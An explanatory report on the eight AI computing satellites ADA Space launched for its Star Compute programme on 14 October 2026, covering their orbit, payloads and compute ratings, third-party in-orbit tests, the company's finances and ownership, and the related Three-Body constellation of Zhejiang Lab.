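# The eight AI computing satellites China launched in October 2026: payloads and computing capability

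## What was launched on 14 October 2026?

At 19:40 Beijing time (11:40 UTC) on 14 October 2026, a Zhuque-2E rocket carried ten satellites into orbit from the Dongfeng commercial space innovation pilot zone, at the Jiuquan launch site in north-west China. Eight are computing satellites, whose main payload is a computer that processes data in orbit. The Chinese company ADA Space, also called Guoxing Aerospace (国星宇航), built them. They belong to Group 02 of Star Compute (星算), its programme for a network of 2,800 such satellites. The 12 satellites of Group 01 have been in orbit since May 2025. The other two satellites on the rocket came from Lanta Intelligence, a subsidiary of the rocket's maker, LandSpace, and test laser communication. 新华网's *一箭十星 朱雀二号改进型遥四运载火箭发射成功* (2026), which the state news agency Xinhua published about 100 minutes after lift-off, identifies all ten by number.

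The Zhuque-2E has two stages and burns methane with liquid oxygen. It is 55.9 metres long and has a launch mass of 267 tonnes, according to Space Launch Now's database entry *Zhuque-2E Block 2*. The rocket that flew on 14 October was designated Y4. This is a serial number rather than a flight count, since Y7 had flown 29 days earlier, according to 孟, 沈 and colleagues (2026), in *湖嘉造火箭 台州组卫星 朱雀二号改进型遥四运载火箭发射成功*. The 14 October launch was the tenth flight of the Zhuque-2 series.

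The two customers' satellites differed in weight, shape and size. LandSpace therefore mounted them on the faces of a square column inside the rocket's 4.2-metre nose fairing and worked out a release order that would prevent collisions (宋, 2026, *朱雀二号改进型遥四一箭十星，搭载计算星座组网卫星*, from an interview with the company).

### The eight satellites and their orbit

Each ADA Space satellite has a number in the company's StarEra series (星时代, or Xingshidai in Western catalogues) and its own name. The names below come from the company, as reported by the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网) in *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026). The English versions are translations.

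| Number | Chinese name | In English |
|---|---|---|
| StarEra-39 | “东太空”号 | East Space |
| StarEra-44 | “东方天算”号 | Eastern Sky Computing |
| StarEra-45 | “琏升国星一号” | Liansheng Guoxing-1 |
| StarEra-46 | “名创优品yoyo”号 | Miniso YOYO |
| StarEra-47 | “《对话》号” | Dialogue |
| StarEra-48 | “四川科技”号 | Sichuan Science and Technology |
| StarEra-49 | “铂力特”号 | Bolite |
| StarEra-50 | “天铁科技－卫星隔振”号 | Tiantie Technology – Satellite Vibration Isolation |

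Several of these names belong to sponsors, such as the retailer Miniso. 中金在线's *宇算星河打破“天上拍照、地面计算”范式* (2026) reports that two satellites reached orbit at 19:40 the same evening, and that another company, 宇算星河 (Yusuan Xinghe), counts them as the first of its own computing network. No other rocket reached orbit that day, so those two are presumably among the ten.

It is also unclear whether Group 02 is complete. Yicai Global's *China's LandSpace Sends 10 New Satellites Into Space* (2026) describes the eight as the first of the group, which implies more will follow. But in November, ADA Space described Group 02 as a constellation of eight satellites.

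The orbit is the part of the record that depends least on the companies. Jonathan's Space Report (2026), a newsletter by the astronomer and launch cataloguer Jonathan McDowell, lists the flight as 2026-234, with a height of 519 by 536 kilometres and an inclination of 97.5 degrees to the equator. At that height a satellite circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, or about 15 times a day. The inclination takes it close to both poles. It also lets the Earth's equatorial bulge turn the plane of the orbit by about one degree a day, the same rate at which the Earth moves around the sun. The plane therefore keeps the same angle to the sun all year, which makes the orbit sun-synchronous.

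宋 adds that the eight satellites fly in a dawn-dusk orbit, a sun-synchronous orbit whose plane lies close to the boundary between day and night. They therefore spend little time in the Earth's shadow, and their solar panels work almost continuously for most of the year. The launch time fits such an orbit, because a rocket has to leave when the Earth's rotation brings its pad under the intended plane. At Jiuquan, about 100 degrees east, 11:40 UTC is roughly 18:20 local solar time, near dusk.

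Jonathan's Space Report gives no mass for the satellites, but the rocket's capacity sets a rough upper limit. LandSpace rates the rocket at four tonnes to a 500-kilometre sun-synchronous orbit, slightly lower than the orbit reached here. Ten satellites within that limit would average at most 400 kilograms each, and somewhat less after subtracting the mounting column. Individual satellites could differ widely from this average, because one heavy satellite with a large computer could have flown with several light ones.

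ADA Space listed the equipment for the group as a whole and did not say at launch that all eight satellites carry all of it. The payloads are high-performance computers, laser terminals for links between satellites and to the ground, and low-light cameras for photographing the Earth. A liquid cooling loop of the 10-kilowatt class and very large radiator panels that unfold in orbit remove heat from the computers. The company said it would test the cooling equipment and the laser network, and train a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) on board.

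### What a computing satellite does

A conventional Earth-observation satellite takes pictures, stores them, and transmits them when it passes over a ground station. Computers on the ground then analyse them. *一箭十星！浙产火箭朱雀二号送“算力”上天* (2026), an article in the Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报, gives the usual objections to this arrangement. Most of the pictures show ocean, desert or cloud, and the satellite has to discard whatever it cannot send during the little more than ten minutes a day when it is in contact with its ground station. A satellite with a capable computer can analyse the pictures itself and send down only the result, such as the position of a forest fire. According to the article, this cuts the time needed to get a result from days to minutes or even seconds.

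The argument is sound in principle, but its strength depends on the ground network. The newspaper names no source for its claim that over 90 per cent of satellite data is lost in space. Ten-odd minutes of daily contact is plausible for a satellite with a single ground station at middle latitudes, but an operator with stations near the poles can reach a satellite in this kind of orbit on most of its 15 daily trips around the Earth. The case is much stronger for fire warnings, which are urgent and only a few bytes long, than for mapping, where the customer wants the images themselves.

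ADA Space also wants the satellites to compute for users on the ground, such as a robot that works in a remote area and cannot carry a large computer. The case for this use depends on users lacking a good connection to a data centre. The shortage of downlink time does not support it, because the users' data starts on the ground and has to be sent up first.

### Inference and training

The AI models discussed here each consist of a very large set of numbers called weights. *Training* sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the "loss"), works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times. *Inference* means running the finished model without changing its weights. The computer takes an input, uses the weights in a series of multiplications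 and additions, and produces an answer.

Training a model takes more computation and memory than running it (inference). By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs two operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in inference, one multiplication and one addition, and about six in training, because the backward step takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward one. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 64 billion operations per token for inference and 192 billion for training. The difference in memory is larger still. Inference can run with one or two bytes per weight, plus working space, while a standard training method needs about 16, because the computer has to store the corrections and their running averages as well as the weights. Engineers often save memory by freezing the model and training only a small set of added weights. *Full-parameter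 training* changes every weight, so it cannot save memory this way.

The plan for Star Compute includes 2,800 satellites, 2,400 for inference and 400 for training, according to *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026). Deng counts training in orbit among the most significant of the planned experiments and calls it a step beyond the earlier practice of sending finished models up to satellites.

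### TOPS, POPS and PFLOPS

Makers of AI hardware state its speed in operations per second, and normally count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. One TOPS is a trillion (10¹²) operations per second, and one POPS is a thousand TOPS, or 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chinese reports often shorten the unit to "P". 都市快报, for example, gives 50P for the whole of Star Compute and explains this as 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. One PFLOPS is also 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the "FL" specifies that the operations use floating-point numbers.

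An 8-bit integer can take 256 evenly spaced values, usually the whole numbers from −128 to 127. An 8-bit floating-point number (FP8) uses some of its bits as an exponent, as in scientific notation, so its values are close together near zero and far apart further out. One common version of FP8 reaches 448 and has steps of about 0.002 near zero. Integers are often good enough for inference, when the weights no longer change and engineers can choose a suitable scale for them in advance. Floating-point numbers are much better suited to training, because the corrections a computer calculates range from very small to fairly large.

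A figure in POPS cannot simply be added to one in PFLOPS, even though both count 10¹⁵ operations per second. A chip has a separate rating for each kind of number, and the ratio between the ratings varies by design. For example, a chip rated at 1 POPS on 8-bit integers and 0.5 PFLOPS on 16-bit floating-point numbers does not have a combined speed of 1.5, because the two ratings describe the same circuits doing one job or the other. For Star Compute, ADA Space gives the programme's total as about 50 POPS and the speed of one Group 02 satellite as 32 PFLOPS (FP8). Subtracting 32 from 50 gives the share of the remaining satellites only if the company used the FP8 rating in its total, or if that satellite is equally fast on integers.

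Both figures are also rated computing power, the peak speed implied by the hardware's specification. Real workloads run slower because processors spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Large training runs on the ground often sustain less than half of the rated speed. In orbit, heat and limited electrical power can reduce the speed further.

### Where the evidence comes from

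At launch, almost everything known about the satellites' equipment came from ADA Space. Deng worked from a statement the company had sent to the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, and 凤凰网 also attributes its list of satellites and payloads to the company. The agreement between the many reports of 14 and 15 October therefore only weakly confirms what is on board. It is better evidence for the launch itself, which LandSpace also announced and McDowell catalogued.

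On 25 November 2026, six weeks after the launch, Hong Kong-listed ADA Space disclosed what it described as the first third-party tests of Group 02 in orbit. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute directly under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, ran the tests. *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026), a report by the financial news service 智通财经, lists three findings. The first covers one satellite's computing power and its work with a language model, the second covers the cooling system, and the third covers an unbroken training run of 45 minutes and 33 seconds. An ACN Newswire press release, *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026), followed on 26 November, as did Deng and Li's article in the Spanish edition of the *People's Daily*, *Proyecto chino “Cómputo Estelar” completa pruebas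 de entrenamiento de modelos de IA* (2026).

According to these accounts, CAICT released the data itself. But 智通财经 neither quotes nor links to a CAICT document, so it is unclear whether outsiders can read a full report. Its article also doesn't describe CAICT's method or mention who commissioned the work. CAICT's engineers may have run their own programs on the satellites, or they may have checked records that ADA Space supplied. Checking records would be a much weaker test.

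Not everything in the disclosure is a measurement by CAICT. The programme's total of about 50 POPS appears in the company's introduction, outside the three points that CAICT confirmed. The 32 PFLOPS figure is among those points, but as a rating. 界面新闻's *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* (2026) welcomed the tests as a way to help distinguish "paper" computing power from the power actually available in orbit, but the 32 PFLOPS it reports is itself a paper figure in that sense. The third point compares the length of the training run with that of a Google prototype, and the company cites public information for the Google figure. A tester with access to the satellite's logs could establish how long the company's own run lasted.

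CAICT is a third party because it is separate from ADA Space, but it is less detached than an independent laboratory would be. Its parent ministry is in charge of industrial policy, and CAICT helps to promote the field. In April 2026 it hosted a conference on the space computing industry with two Beijing government bodies. There, ADA Space announced an earlier success, a system in which AI models on orbiting satellites controlled machines on the ground. 凤凰网 reports that CAICT had tested this system too and that it passed all 19 tests, a result that is hard to interpret without the pass marks. None of this is evidence that CAICT's figures are wrong, and a state institute would risk some embarrassment by certifying a training run that never took place. But CAICT and ADA Space both had an interest in a good result, so the figures would be much more convincing if the method were published or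 if a body with no stake in the industry repeated the tests.

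## Who built, financed and operates the satellites?

ADA Space built all eight satellites, and LandSpace put them into orbit. Ownership of each one is harder to establish. ADA Space sells satellites and operates them for customers who want it to. A satellite can therefore count towards Star Compute even if another organisation paid for it, as is probably true of at least two of the eight.

### The company and its factories

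Lu Chuan (陆川), an engineer with nearly 20 years' experience in AI and communications, founded the company in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, in May 2018. He is still its chairman. The chief executive, Wang Lei (王磊), was previously deputy director of the satellite remote sensing department at the government's National Disaster Reduction Center.

According to the draft prospectus (2026) it filed for its share sale, ADA Space launched its first satellite with onboard AI in December 2018. The company was only seven months old and had help from partners, who until July 2021 generally designed the spacecraft while ADA Space concentrated on the AI computer. Since then it has developed its satellites independently, completing 22 by May 2026, although it does not make every part itself. For example, it has hired an outside firm to develop AI computing modules, under a licence that covers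 only mainland China.

ADA Space held a ceremony on 1 September 2026 to send off the eight Group 02 satellites from its base in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划02组首批8颗卫星将于近期择机发射* (2026). The base has about 4,400 square metres of floor space and opened in February 2026. The company needs six to nine months to develop and test a satellite, so work on the eight must have started at about the time the base opened, or earlier at another site.

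ADA Space also has an assembly centre in Chengdu, a site in Jiaxing that tests whether satellites can withstand vibration and vacuum, and a much larger plant in Chongzhou that 3D-prints satellite structures. The company says these facilities can handle satellites of up to 500 kilograms, which is consistent with the rough upper limit on mass set by the rocket's capacity.

### Revenue, losses and customers

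ADA Space has lost money in every period for which it has published accounts. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from 中金在线's *国星宇航募7.5亿港元首日破发 锦信晶科能源浮亏3.5%* (2026), a report on the company's first day of trading.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss | Cash flow from operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 507.5 | 139.3 | −313.5 |
| 2024 | 553.5 | 177.2 | −212.5 |
| 2025 | 702.7 | 255.9 | +8.2 |
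| First half of 2025 | 241.3 | 192.0 | not given |
| First half of 2026 | 226.1 | 150.8 | +61.2 |

In 2025, 63 per cent of the revenue came from services that use satellite data, such as 3D models of cities and monitoring systems for local governments. Sales of computing satellites brought in 225 million yuan, or 32 per cent, up from 78 million in 2024 and nothing in 2023. The gross margin on these satellites, the share of the price left after direct costs, was only 7.6 per cent in 2025 because one project cost more than the customer had agreed to pay.

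Three large items account for much of the 2025 loss. ADA Space spent 152 million yuan on research and development, gave staff and consultants shares worth 93 million, and wrote off 95 million that it no longer expected to collect, mainly from bills more than two years old. The shares and the write-offs used no cash that year, which helps explain how the company reported both a large loss and a small cash surplus.

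Five customers provided 78 per cent of ADA Space's revenue in 2025. The company identifies them only by letter, but describes four as state-owned companies or state institutions. These four provided just over half of the total. Two of them bought satellites or related services. One, a state-owned company in Sichuan, paid 120 million yuan. The other is a research institution in Zhejiang that specialises in intelligent computing. That description fits Zhejiang Lab, the partner on Group 01 according to China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites*.

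### Who paid for Group 02?

No separate cost figure for Group 02 has come to light, but ADA Space's orders give a rough estimate of 270 million yuan for the eight satellites. In May 2026 the company had orders for 37 AI satellites worth 1.23 billion yuan, or about 33 million each. The estimate could be well off, because it uses selling prices and averages different kinds of satellites, and one with an unusually large computer would probably cost more than the average.

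The company had the money to pay for the satellites. In April 2026 it raised 3.55 billion yuan in a private funding round that valued it at 11.6 billion yuan. The round raised roughly five times as much as the company's later stock exchange listing. The listing proceeds arrived a month after the launch, too late to pay for the satellites directly, although some may go towards repaying loans that paid for them.

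ADA Space needed several attempts to list in Hong Kong. Its first application expired after six months, and it filed again on 25 August 2025, according to Taibo Network's *Guoxing Aerospace's IPO prospectus update* (2025). It filed another draft in May 2026. The company then passed the exchange's hearing and published its updated documents on 29 October, 15 days after the launch, according to The Bamboo Works' *Adaspace edges up in Hong Kong trading debut*.

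ADA Space sold 30.1 million shares at HK$24.90, the bottom of its advertised range, and trading began in Hong Kong on 13 November. Retail investors applied for 3.43 times the shares set aside for them, and institutions for 1.79 times theirs, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI satellite maker Adaspace slips in Hong Kong debut* (2026). The sale raised HK$750 million, or HK$652 million after expenses. The shares closed their first day down 3.5 per cent at HK$24.02, which valued the company at HK$14.47 billion (东方财富网's *国星宇航登陆港交所主板 港股迎来“太空AI第一股”* (2026)).

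中金在线 lists the planned uses of the proceeds as a new centre in Shenzhen, research and development, investments and acquisitions, loan repayment, and working capital. AsiaOne also lists satellite production. Neither mentions Group 02. At 33 million yuan each, the 2,800 satellites in the full Star Compute plan would cost more than 90 billion yuan. Mass production should lower the price, but the company would still have to raise far more than it has so far, or find customers to buy most of the satellites.

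### Shareholders

The shares sold in November make up about 5 per cent of the company (东方财富网's *“太空AI第一股”国星宇航登陆港股，上市首日早盘两度破发* (2026)). Two investors had committed to buying before the sale opened. Jinxin (锦信) took shares worth HK$55 million, and an investment company of the solar-panel maker Jinko took HK$5 million.

Lu is the central shareholder, and in May 2026 he controlled 30.8 per cent of the votes. He held 22.8 per cent through three partnerships that he runs, and the rest through voting agreements that were due to end just before the listing. If nothing else changed, the new shares would have reduced his part to a little under 22 per cent. That is a strong position, though not outright control, in a company with many smaller shareholders.

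It is less clear how much of the company the state owns. The draft prospectus names several private-equity partnerships among the earlier investors, including one set up in January 2026, but their names do not show whose money is in them. State money is common in the industry. *Orbital geopolitics*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, examined 100 Chinese space companies and found that only 24 per cent had disclosed no state-linked funding. ADA Space may well have state-linked shareholders too, but an industry average is no guide to the size of their holdings.

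### The names on the satellites

凤凰网 lists the names of the eight satellites but does not explain them. The names are poor evidence of who owns the satellites, because ADA Space sells "naming and branding services". Its accounts group this income with sales of satellite parts and teaching materials. The category brought in 32 million yuan in 2025, with a gross margin of 57 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent for computing satellites.

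| Satellite | Who or what is behind the name | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Miniso YOYO | A retail chain | Sponsor |
| Dialogue | A business talk show on Chinese state television | Sponsor or publicity partner |
| Tiantie Technology – Satellite Vibration Isolation | A maker of vibration-damping products | Contract partner; may also supply a part |
| Bolite | Bright Laser Technologies (铂力特), a 3D-printing company | Possibly a supplier |
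| Liansheng Guoxing-1 | Liansheng (琏升) and ADA Space, whose Chinese name is Guoxing | Unknown |
| Sichuan Science and Technology | Not identified | Unknown |
| East Space | Not identified | Unknown |
| Eastern Sky Computing | Not identified | Unknown |

Tiantie is the only one of these with a documented agreement. On 13 October 2025, a year and a day before the launch, it signed a "strategic cooperation agreement" with ADA Space for a Tiantie computing satellite, at an event in Tai'an where ADA Space presented Group 02 (Taibo Network's *The "Libra 10" satellite made its debut* (2025)). Such an agreement could cover the purchase of a satellite, a sponsorship, or a test of Tiantie's products in orbit. The words "vibration isolation" in the name suggest a test, since satellites need protection from shaking during launch and cameras and laser terminals need a steady mount, but they could equally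 be an advertisement for Tiantie's products.

Bright Laser may be a supplier, because it makes metal 3D printers and printed parts, and ADA Space's plant in Chongzhou prints satellite structures with lasers. But no published contract connects the two companies to this satellite. Miniso is probably a sponsor, because a retailer has little use for a computer in orbit. None of the eight names proves that the organisation behind it owns any part of a satellite.

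### Yusuan Xinghe and the question of ownership

Yusuan Xinghe counts two satellites launched on 14 October as the first of its own network, but its name is not on any of the eight. 中金在线's October article describes the two as the start of a planned group of 24, named after the Pazhou district of Guangzhou, which the company wants in operation within three years. The article does not mention the rocket or the builder.

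These two are almost certainly among ADA Space's eight. No other rocket reached orbit that day, and Yusuan Xinghe gives the time as 19:40, when the Zhuque-2E lifted off. A rocket takes several minutes to reach orbit, so both companies' announcements use the lift-off time loosely for the whole event. The only other satellites aboard were Lanta Intelligence's two laser test satellites, which do not fit the description of a first pair of computing satellites, and an earlier pair in that series flew in November 2024 (Yicai Global).

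It is not known which two they are. "East Space" and "Eastern Sky Computing" are candidates because neither has a known sponsor, but "Sichuan Science and Technology" could also be one of the two.

Yusuan Xinghe most likely bought the two satellites. Under ADA Space's usual sales contract, the company develops and builds a satellite and arranges its deployment, and the risk passes to the customer either when the satellite is working in orbit or when it passes inspection at the factory. ADA Space then monitors and commands the satellite if the customer orders that service. If so, Yusuan Xinghe owns two of the eight and ADA Space probably operates them. Yusuan Xinghe may instead have rented computing time or bought a share in the satellites. The statement that ADA Space developed all eight is consistent with either arrangement, because a satellite's developer need not own it.

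The same satellites can therefore appear in two companies' plans. For example, both ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab include the Group 01 satellites in theirs. Adding up company announcements will count some of China's computing satellites twice.

ADA Space gave up its surveying and mapping licence in February 2026, which limits what it can do as operator. Its customers must now hire a licensed company to collect images from their satellites, send them to the ground and decode them. ADA Space said it did this to concentrate on its main business. Separately, it stopped making true-to-life 3D maps, because Chinese law bars companies with foreign investors from that work and the Hong Kong listing would bring in such investors. Since Group 02 carries low-light cameras, another company probably has to handle at least some of their images.

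### LandSpace and the shared launch

LandSpace (蓝箭航天), a private rocket company, supplied the rocket and the launch. In March 2026, ADA Space signed a contract with a launch provider it did not name to launch eight computing satellites that year. This is presumably the contract that LandSpace fulfilled in October.

Ma Haijing, head of LandSpace's marketing department, told Yicai Global that the launch was the company's first commercial success in the new field of computing constellations. Ma said that combining satellites from different customers lets LandSpace fill more of the rocket's capacity and helps lower each customer's cost. The second customer on this flight was LandSpace's own subsidiary, Lanta Intelligence, so the launch also served LandSpace's plans for laser communication.

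Neither company has disclosed the launch price. MERICS estimates that launches in China cost about 150,000 yuan per kilogram. At that rate, launching a 200-kilogram satellite would cost 30 million yuan, nearly as much as the average price in ADA Space's order book. So either ADA Space paid much less than this rate, the satellites weigh well under 200 kilograms, or its customers pay for launches separately.

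ADA Space has no rockets of its own, and its draft prospectus lists launch delays and failures first among its business risks. In February 2021 it lost two AI computers worth 1.8 million yuan because of a fault involving another company's rocket. In January 2026 it lost two experimental satellites, which had cost 8.4 million yuan to make, on the first flight of a new rocket. It had paid only about 200,000 yuan for that launch and had no insurance. For Group 02 it chose a more established rocket, from a series that had already flown nine times.

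### Government and military links

State-owned companies and institutions are among ADA Space's largest customers, and several local governments use its monitoring systems. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has also supported the company for years. According to the draft prospectus, the ministry shortlisted ADA Space for an AI innovation programme in 2019, named it a winner in March 2021, and selected its space computing centre for another programme in June 2025. The ministry had therefore already backed the company when CAICT, which belongs to the ministry, tested Group 02 in orbit. ADA Space disclosed those tests on 25 November 2026.

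ADA Space has no known military customer and no known export-control listing, such as an entry on the US Entity List. The company does not name its main customers, so the lack of a known military customer is only weak evidence that it has none. MERICS describes China's planned satellite networks as serving both civilian and military users, and satellites that can analyse images and exchange data by laser would be useful to both. But the MERICS report is mainly about satellite internet and gives no evidence that the Chinese military uses ADA Space's satellites.

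## Which earlier satellites do they join?

The eight Group 02 satellites join the 12 of Group 01, which ADA Space also built, and bring Star Compute to 20 satellites. Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit research institute in Hangzhou backed by Zhejiang province, supplied Group 01's core payloads and counts those 12 satellites as the first of its own network, the Three-Body Computing Constellation.

ADA Space intends to connect the new satellites to Group 01 in orbit, as 第一财经 reported in September. This was still a plan in late November. 智通财经 lists three findings from the CAICT tests, and none concerns a link between the two groups.

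### From small onboard computers to Group 01

Eight months before Group 01, ADA Space had already flown a Zhejiang Lab computer, the Zhijia X2, on its StarEra-21 satellite, which launched from the sea near Haiyang in eastern China on 24 September 2024. The lab's first onboard computer, the Zhijia X1 (智加X1), had reached orbit that February, and engineers ran more than 100 tests on it over the next half-year. *浙产AI卫星携最强“芯”飞向太空* (王 and 季, 2024) describes the X2 as a palm-sized black box that weighs less than a kilogram and has a rated computing power of 32 TOPS. The X2 used half as much power as the X1 and was more than 30 per cent smaller and lighter.

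For comparison, Microsoft's Copilot+ laptops reach about 40 TOPS, according to Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space*. The X2's tasks were correspondingly modest. It could recognise thick cloud so that the satellite took fewer useless pictures, shrink images to a tenth of their size, and detect and repair some of its own software faults. Li Chao, who helped lead the work at Zhejiang Lab, said a single picture could be four or five gigabytes, so compression alone would have been useful.

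In November 2024, ADA Space's founder, Lu Chuan, and his partners presented Star Compute at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, near Hangzhou. The same event marked the start of the first Three-Body satellites, according to IT之家's *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (2026). The two programmes were therefore made public together, and the same 12 satellites were the first step in both.

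戴 (2026), in *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转*, reports that those satellites launched nine months after the project was approved. That puts the approval in about August 2024, so the partners committed to 12 satellites before the X2 reached orbit.

A Long March 2D rocket launched Group 01 from Jiuquan at 12:12 Beijing time on 14 May 2025. ADA Space developed the satellites and Zhejiang Lab the core payloads, which follow the lab's own Three-Body standard, according to cislunarspace.cn's *World's First Space Computing Constellation Successfully Launched*, a summary of Chinese state media reports. The work was divided similarly for StarEra-21, a satellite from an ADA Space subsidiary that carried the lab's computer. The 12 satellites of Group 01 orbit at about 500 kilometres, according to China Daily's *Chinese aerospace leaders engage industrial thrust* (2026). Group 02 orbits at a similar height.

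### Group 01's hardware

The first published figures for Group 01's computing power are inconsistent. Live Science, which used a translation of ADA Space's statement, gave 744 TOPS for each satellite and 5 POPS for all 12 combined, but 12 satellites at 744 TOPS each would total about 8.9 POPS.

The most likely explanation is that the satellites carry computers of different speeds and not all of them reach 744 TOPS. Both 戴 and the national newspaper 光明日报, in *太空互联网离我们还有多远？* (2026), give 744 TOPS as the highest figure for a single satellite. Assuming that 5 POPS is a total rounded to the nearest whole number, no more than seven of the 12 can have the full 744 TOPS, because eight would already provide almost 6 POPS. Alternatively, the company may have left some processors, such as spares, out of the total. No list of the computers on each satellite has been found.

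The average rating of 417 TOPS is still 13 times that of the X2, launched less than eight months earlier.

The 12 satellites have 30 terabytes of storage between them, an average of 2.5 terabytes each, according to TRT Balkan's *China's three-body solution*. At the four or five gigabytes per picture that Li mentioned, they could hold 6,000 to 7,500 uncompressed images in total. The satellites have laser links with a stated speed of up to 100 gigabits per second, but by February 2026 the lab had linked only six of the satellites.

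Group 01 also carries instruments for astronomy. Live Science reported an X-ray polarisation detector on one satellite, but Zhejiang Lab later said there were detectors on two. Polarisation is the direction in which the waves of light or X-rays vibrate, and astronomers use it to study the magnetic fields around violent events. The detectors mainly target gamma-ray bursts. These flashes of high-energy radiation come from collapsing stars and colliding neutron stars, and last from a fraction of a second to several minutes.

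### What Zhejiang Lab has done with Group 01

By February 2026, after almost nine months of testing, Zhejiang Lab had ten AI models running on the satellites. Two of the models have 8 billion parameters each. One analyses images of the Earth, and the other analyses astronomical signals that change over time. eHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* calls these two among the largest AI models in orbit.

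The lab has described four uses of these models:

- In November 2025 the Earth-observation model surveyed 189 square kilometres of north-west China, an area about 14 kilometres across, and picked out stadiums and bridges under heavy snow.
- On 12 November 2025 the satellites found a fire in the north-west while taking routine pictures. A model outlined the fire and its smoke, and classed it as probable straw burning.
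- On 6 February 2026 three satellites worked together to map water. They took images, processed them, passed data to one another, ran a model and sent down the result. The model found the main bodies of water even though the surface had frozen.
- The astronomy model identifies gamma-ray bursts on board, with a stated accuracy of 99 per cent.

The water test tells us the most about the network, because it needed every step to work in sequence on more than one satellite. The fire and the snow survey show that the models can succeed, but not how often they do. A fire service would want to know how many fires the satellites missed and how many false alarms they raised. eHangzhou doesn't give these numbers, and neither does *三体计算星座：让算力乘着卫星上天* (蒋, 宁 and colleagues, 2026), which reports the dates of the fire and the water test.

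The 99 per cent figure for gamma-ray bursts has a similar weakness. A detector in orbit also reacts to solar flares and charged particles, so real bursts may be a small minority of its signals. If 10 of 1,000 signals were real bursts, a program that rejected every signal would be 99 per cent accurate but find no bursts. To judge the model, an astronomer would need to know what share of real bursts it catches and what share of its alarms are false.

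According to 戴, onboard analysis cuts the data sent to the ground roughly 10,000 times, from several hundred megabytes a day to a few tens of kilobytes, and shortens processing from hours to seconds. Speed matters because the glow that follows a burst fades quickly, and other telescopes have to turn towards it while it is still bright. Of the lab's applications, this is perhaps the best argument for a computer in orbit.

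The number of models had grown to 20 by late July 2026, according to 戴 and to 蒋 and colleagues. China Daily had counted ten in early June, including a weather model with only 150 million parameters. Some of the additional models may be on two satellites that joined the Three-Body network on 24 July. The lab says it can install or update a model in orbit within two days.

Almost all of this information comes from Zhejiang Lab itself. 戴 and 蒋 and colleagues visited the lab on the same organised press tour, so their agreement adds little independent support. The Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报 reported without attribution that about 90 per cent of satellite data never reaches the ground, and Wang Jian, the lab's director, gave China Daily nearly the same figure. He leads a programme meant to solve this problem, so he is not a neutral source on its size.

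### One group of satellites, two programmes

Star Compute and the Three-Body Computing Constellation share their first 12 satellites, but they have different leaders and plans.

| | Star Compute | Three-Body Computing Constellation |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | ADA Space, a listed company | Zhejiang Lab, a non-profit institute |
| Satellites in orbit, early December 2026 | 20 | At least 14 |
| Satellites planned | 2,800 | About 1,000 |
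| Planned computing power | About 100,000 P for inference and 1,000,000 P for training | 1,000 POPS |
| Target date | Before 2035 | About 2032 |

The in-orbit counts add up to 34, but 12 satellites appear in both columns, so there are only 22 separate spacecraft. The press has sometimes mixed up the plans. TRT Balkan, for example, attributes 2,800 satellites and 1,000 POPS to the Three-Body network, combining ADA Space's satellite count with Zhejiang Lab's computing target.

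Another error probably comes from translation. eHangzhou puts the finished Three-Body network at 100 quintillion operations per second, which would be 100,000 POPS. The Chinese phrase that 戴 uses for the target, 百亿亿, means 100 × 100 million × 100 million, which is one quintillion (10¹⁸), or 1,000 POPS. China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025), which reports Wang's description of the project on launch day, also gives 1,000 POPS.

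Both organisations have used Group 01. In November 2025, ADA Space uploaded Alibaba's language model Qwen3 to it, and Zhejiang Lab used its models to find the fire and survey the snow-covered area. How the two divide the computing time is not public.

The ownership of the 12 satellites is also unclear. Zhejiang Lab says it neither makes nor owns satellites, but it is probably the Zhejiang research institution among ADA Space's largest customers in 2025. Both could be true if the lab paid for development work or for the use of the satellites and left ownership with ADA Space or someone else. A third party may also have a stake, since TRT Balkan names a high-tech development zone in Neijiang, Sichuan, as a partner.

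The programmes have since diverged. On 24 July 2026, a Lijian-1 rocket launched two satellites for the Three-Body network, and ADA Space is not among the satellites' named builders. *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026), an article on the Zhejiang news site 浙江在线, describes both satellites.

Several organisations built the first, Jitianxing A-04 (吉天星A-04), including the electronics company Yunjian (云尖信息), the chip company MetaX (沐曦), Hangzhou City University and the satellite company Xuntian Qianhe (巡天千河). It carries a Chinese graphics processor and an AI model from Zhejiang Lab that plans the satellite's tasks and monitors its condition. For example, if the model detects too much cloud during a photography task, it stops the task and schedules another attempt. The builders used AI to design the satellite's structure and a 3D printer to make it. They cut the number of components by 80 per cent and the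 weight by 30 per cent, according to 上观新闻's *太空多了颗“上海芯”！力箭一号“一箭五星”发射成功，国产GPU算力入轨* (2026), which does not name the satellite used for comparison.

The second, Xiguang-2 03 (西光贰号03), is a weather satellite. It carries forecasting models from Fudan University, a Shanghai research institute and a Hangzhou company, and is supposed to send down finished forecasts instead of raw measurements. The lab's engineers say this could shorten the process from hours to minutes and produce a forecast each time the satellite passes over China, compared with four a day from the conventional system. Each forecast would cover only the strip below the satellite's path, so it would supplement the conventional system more than replace it.

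Two months later, 光明日报 still gave the Three-Body network's computing power as 5 POPS, the original figure for Group 01. Either the newspaper used an old total, or the new satellites add too little to change the rounded number.

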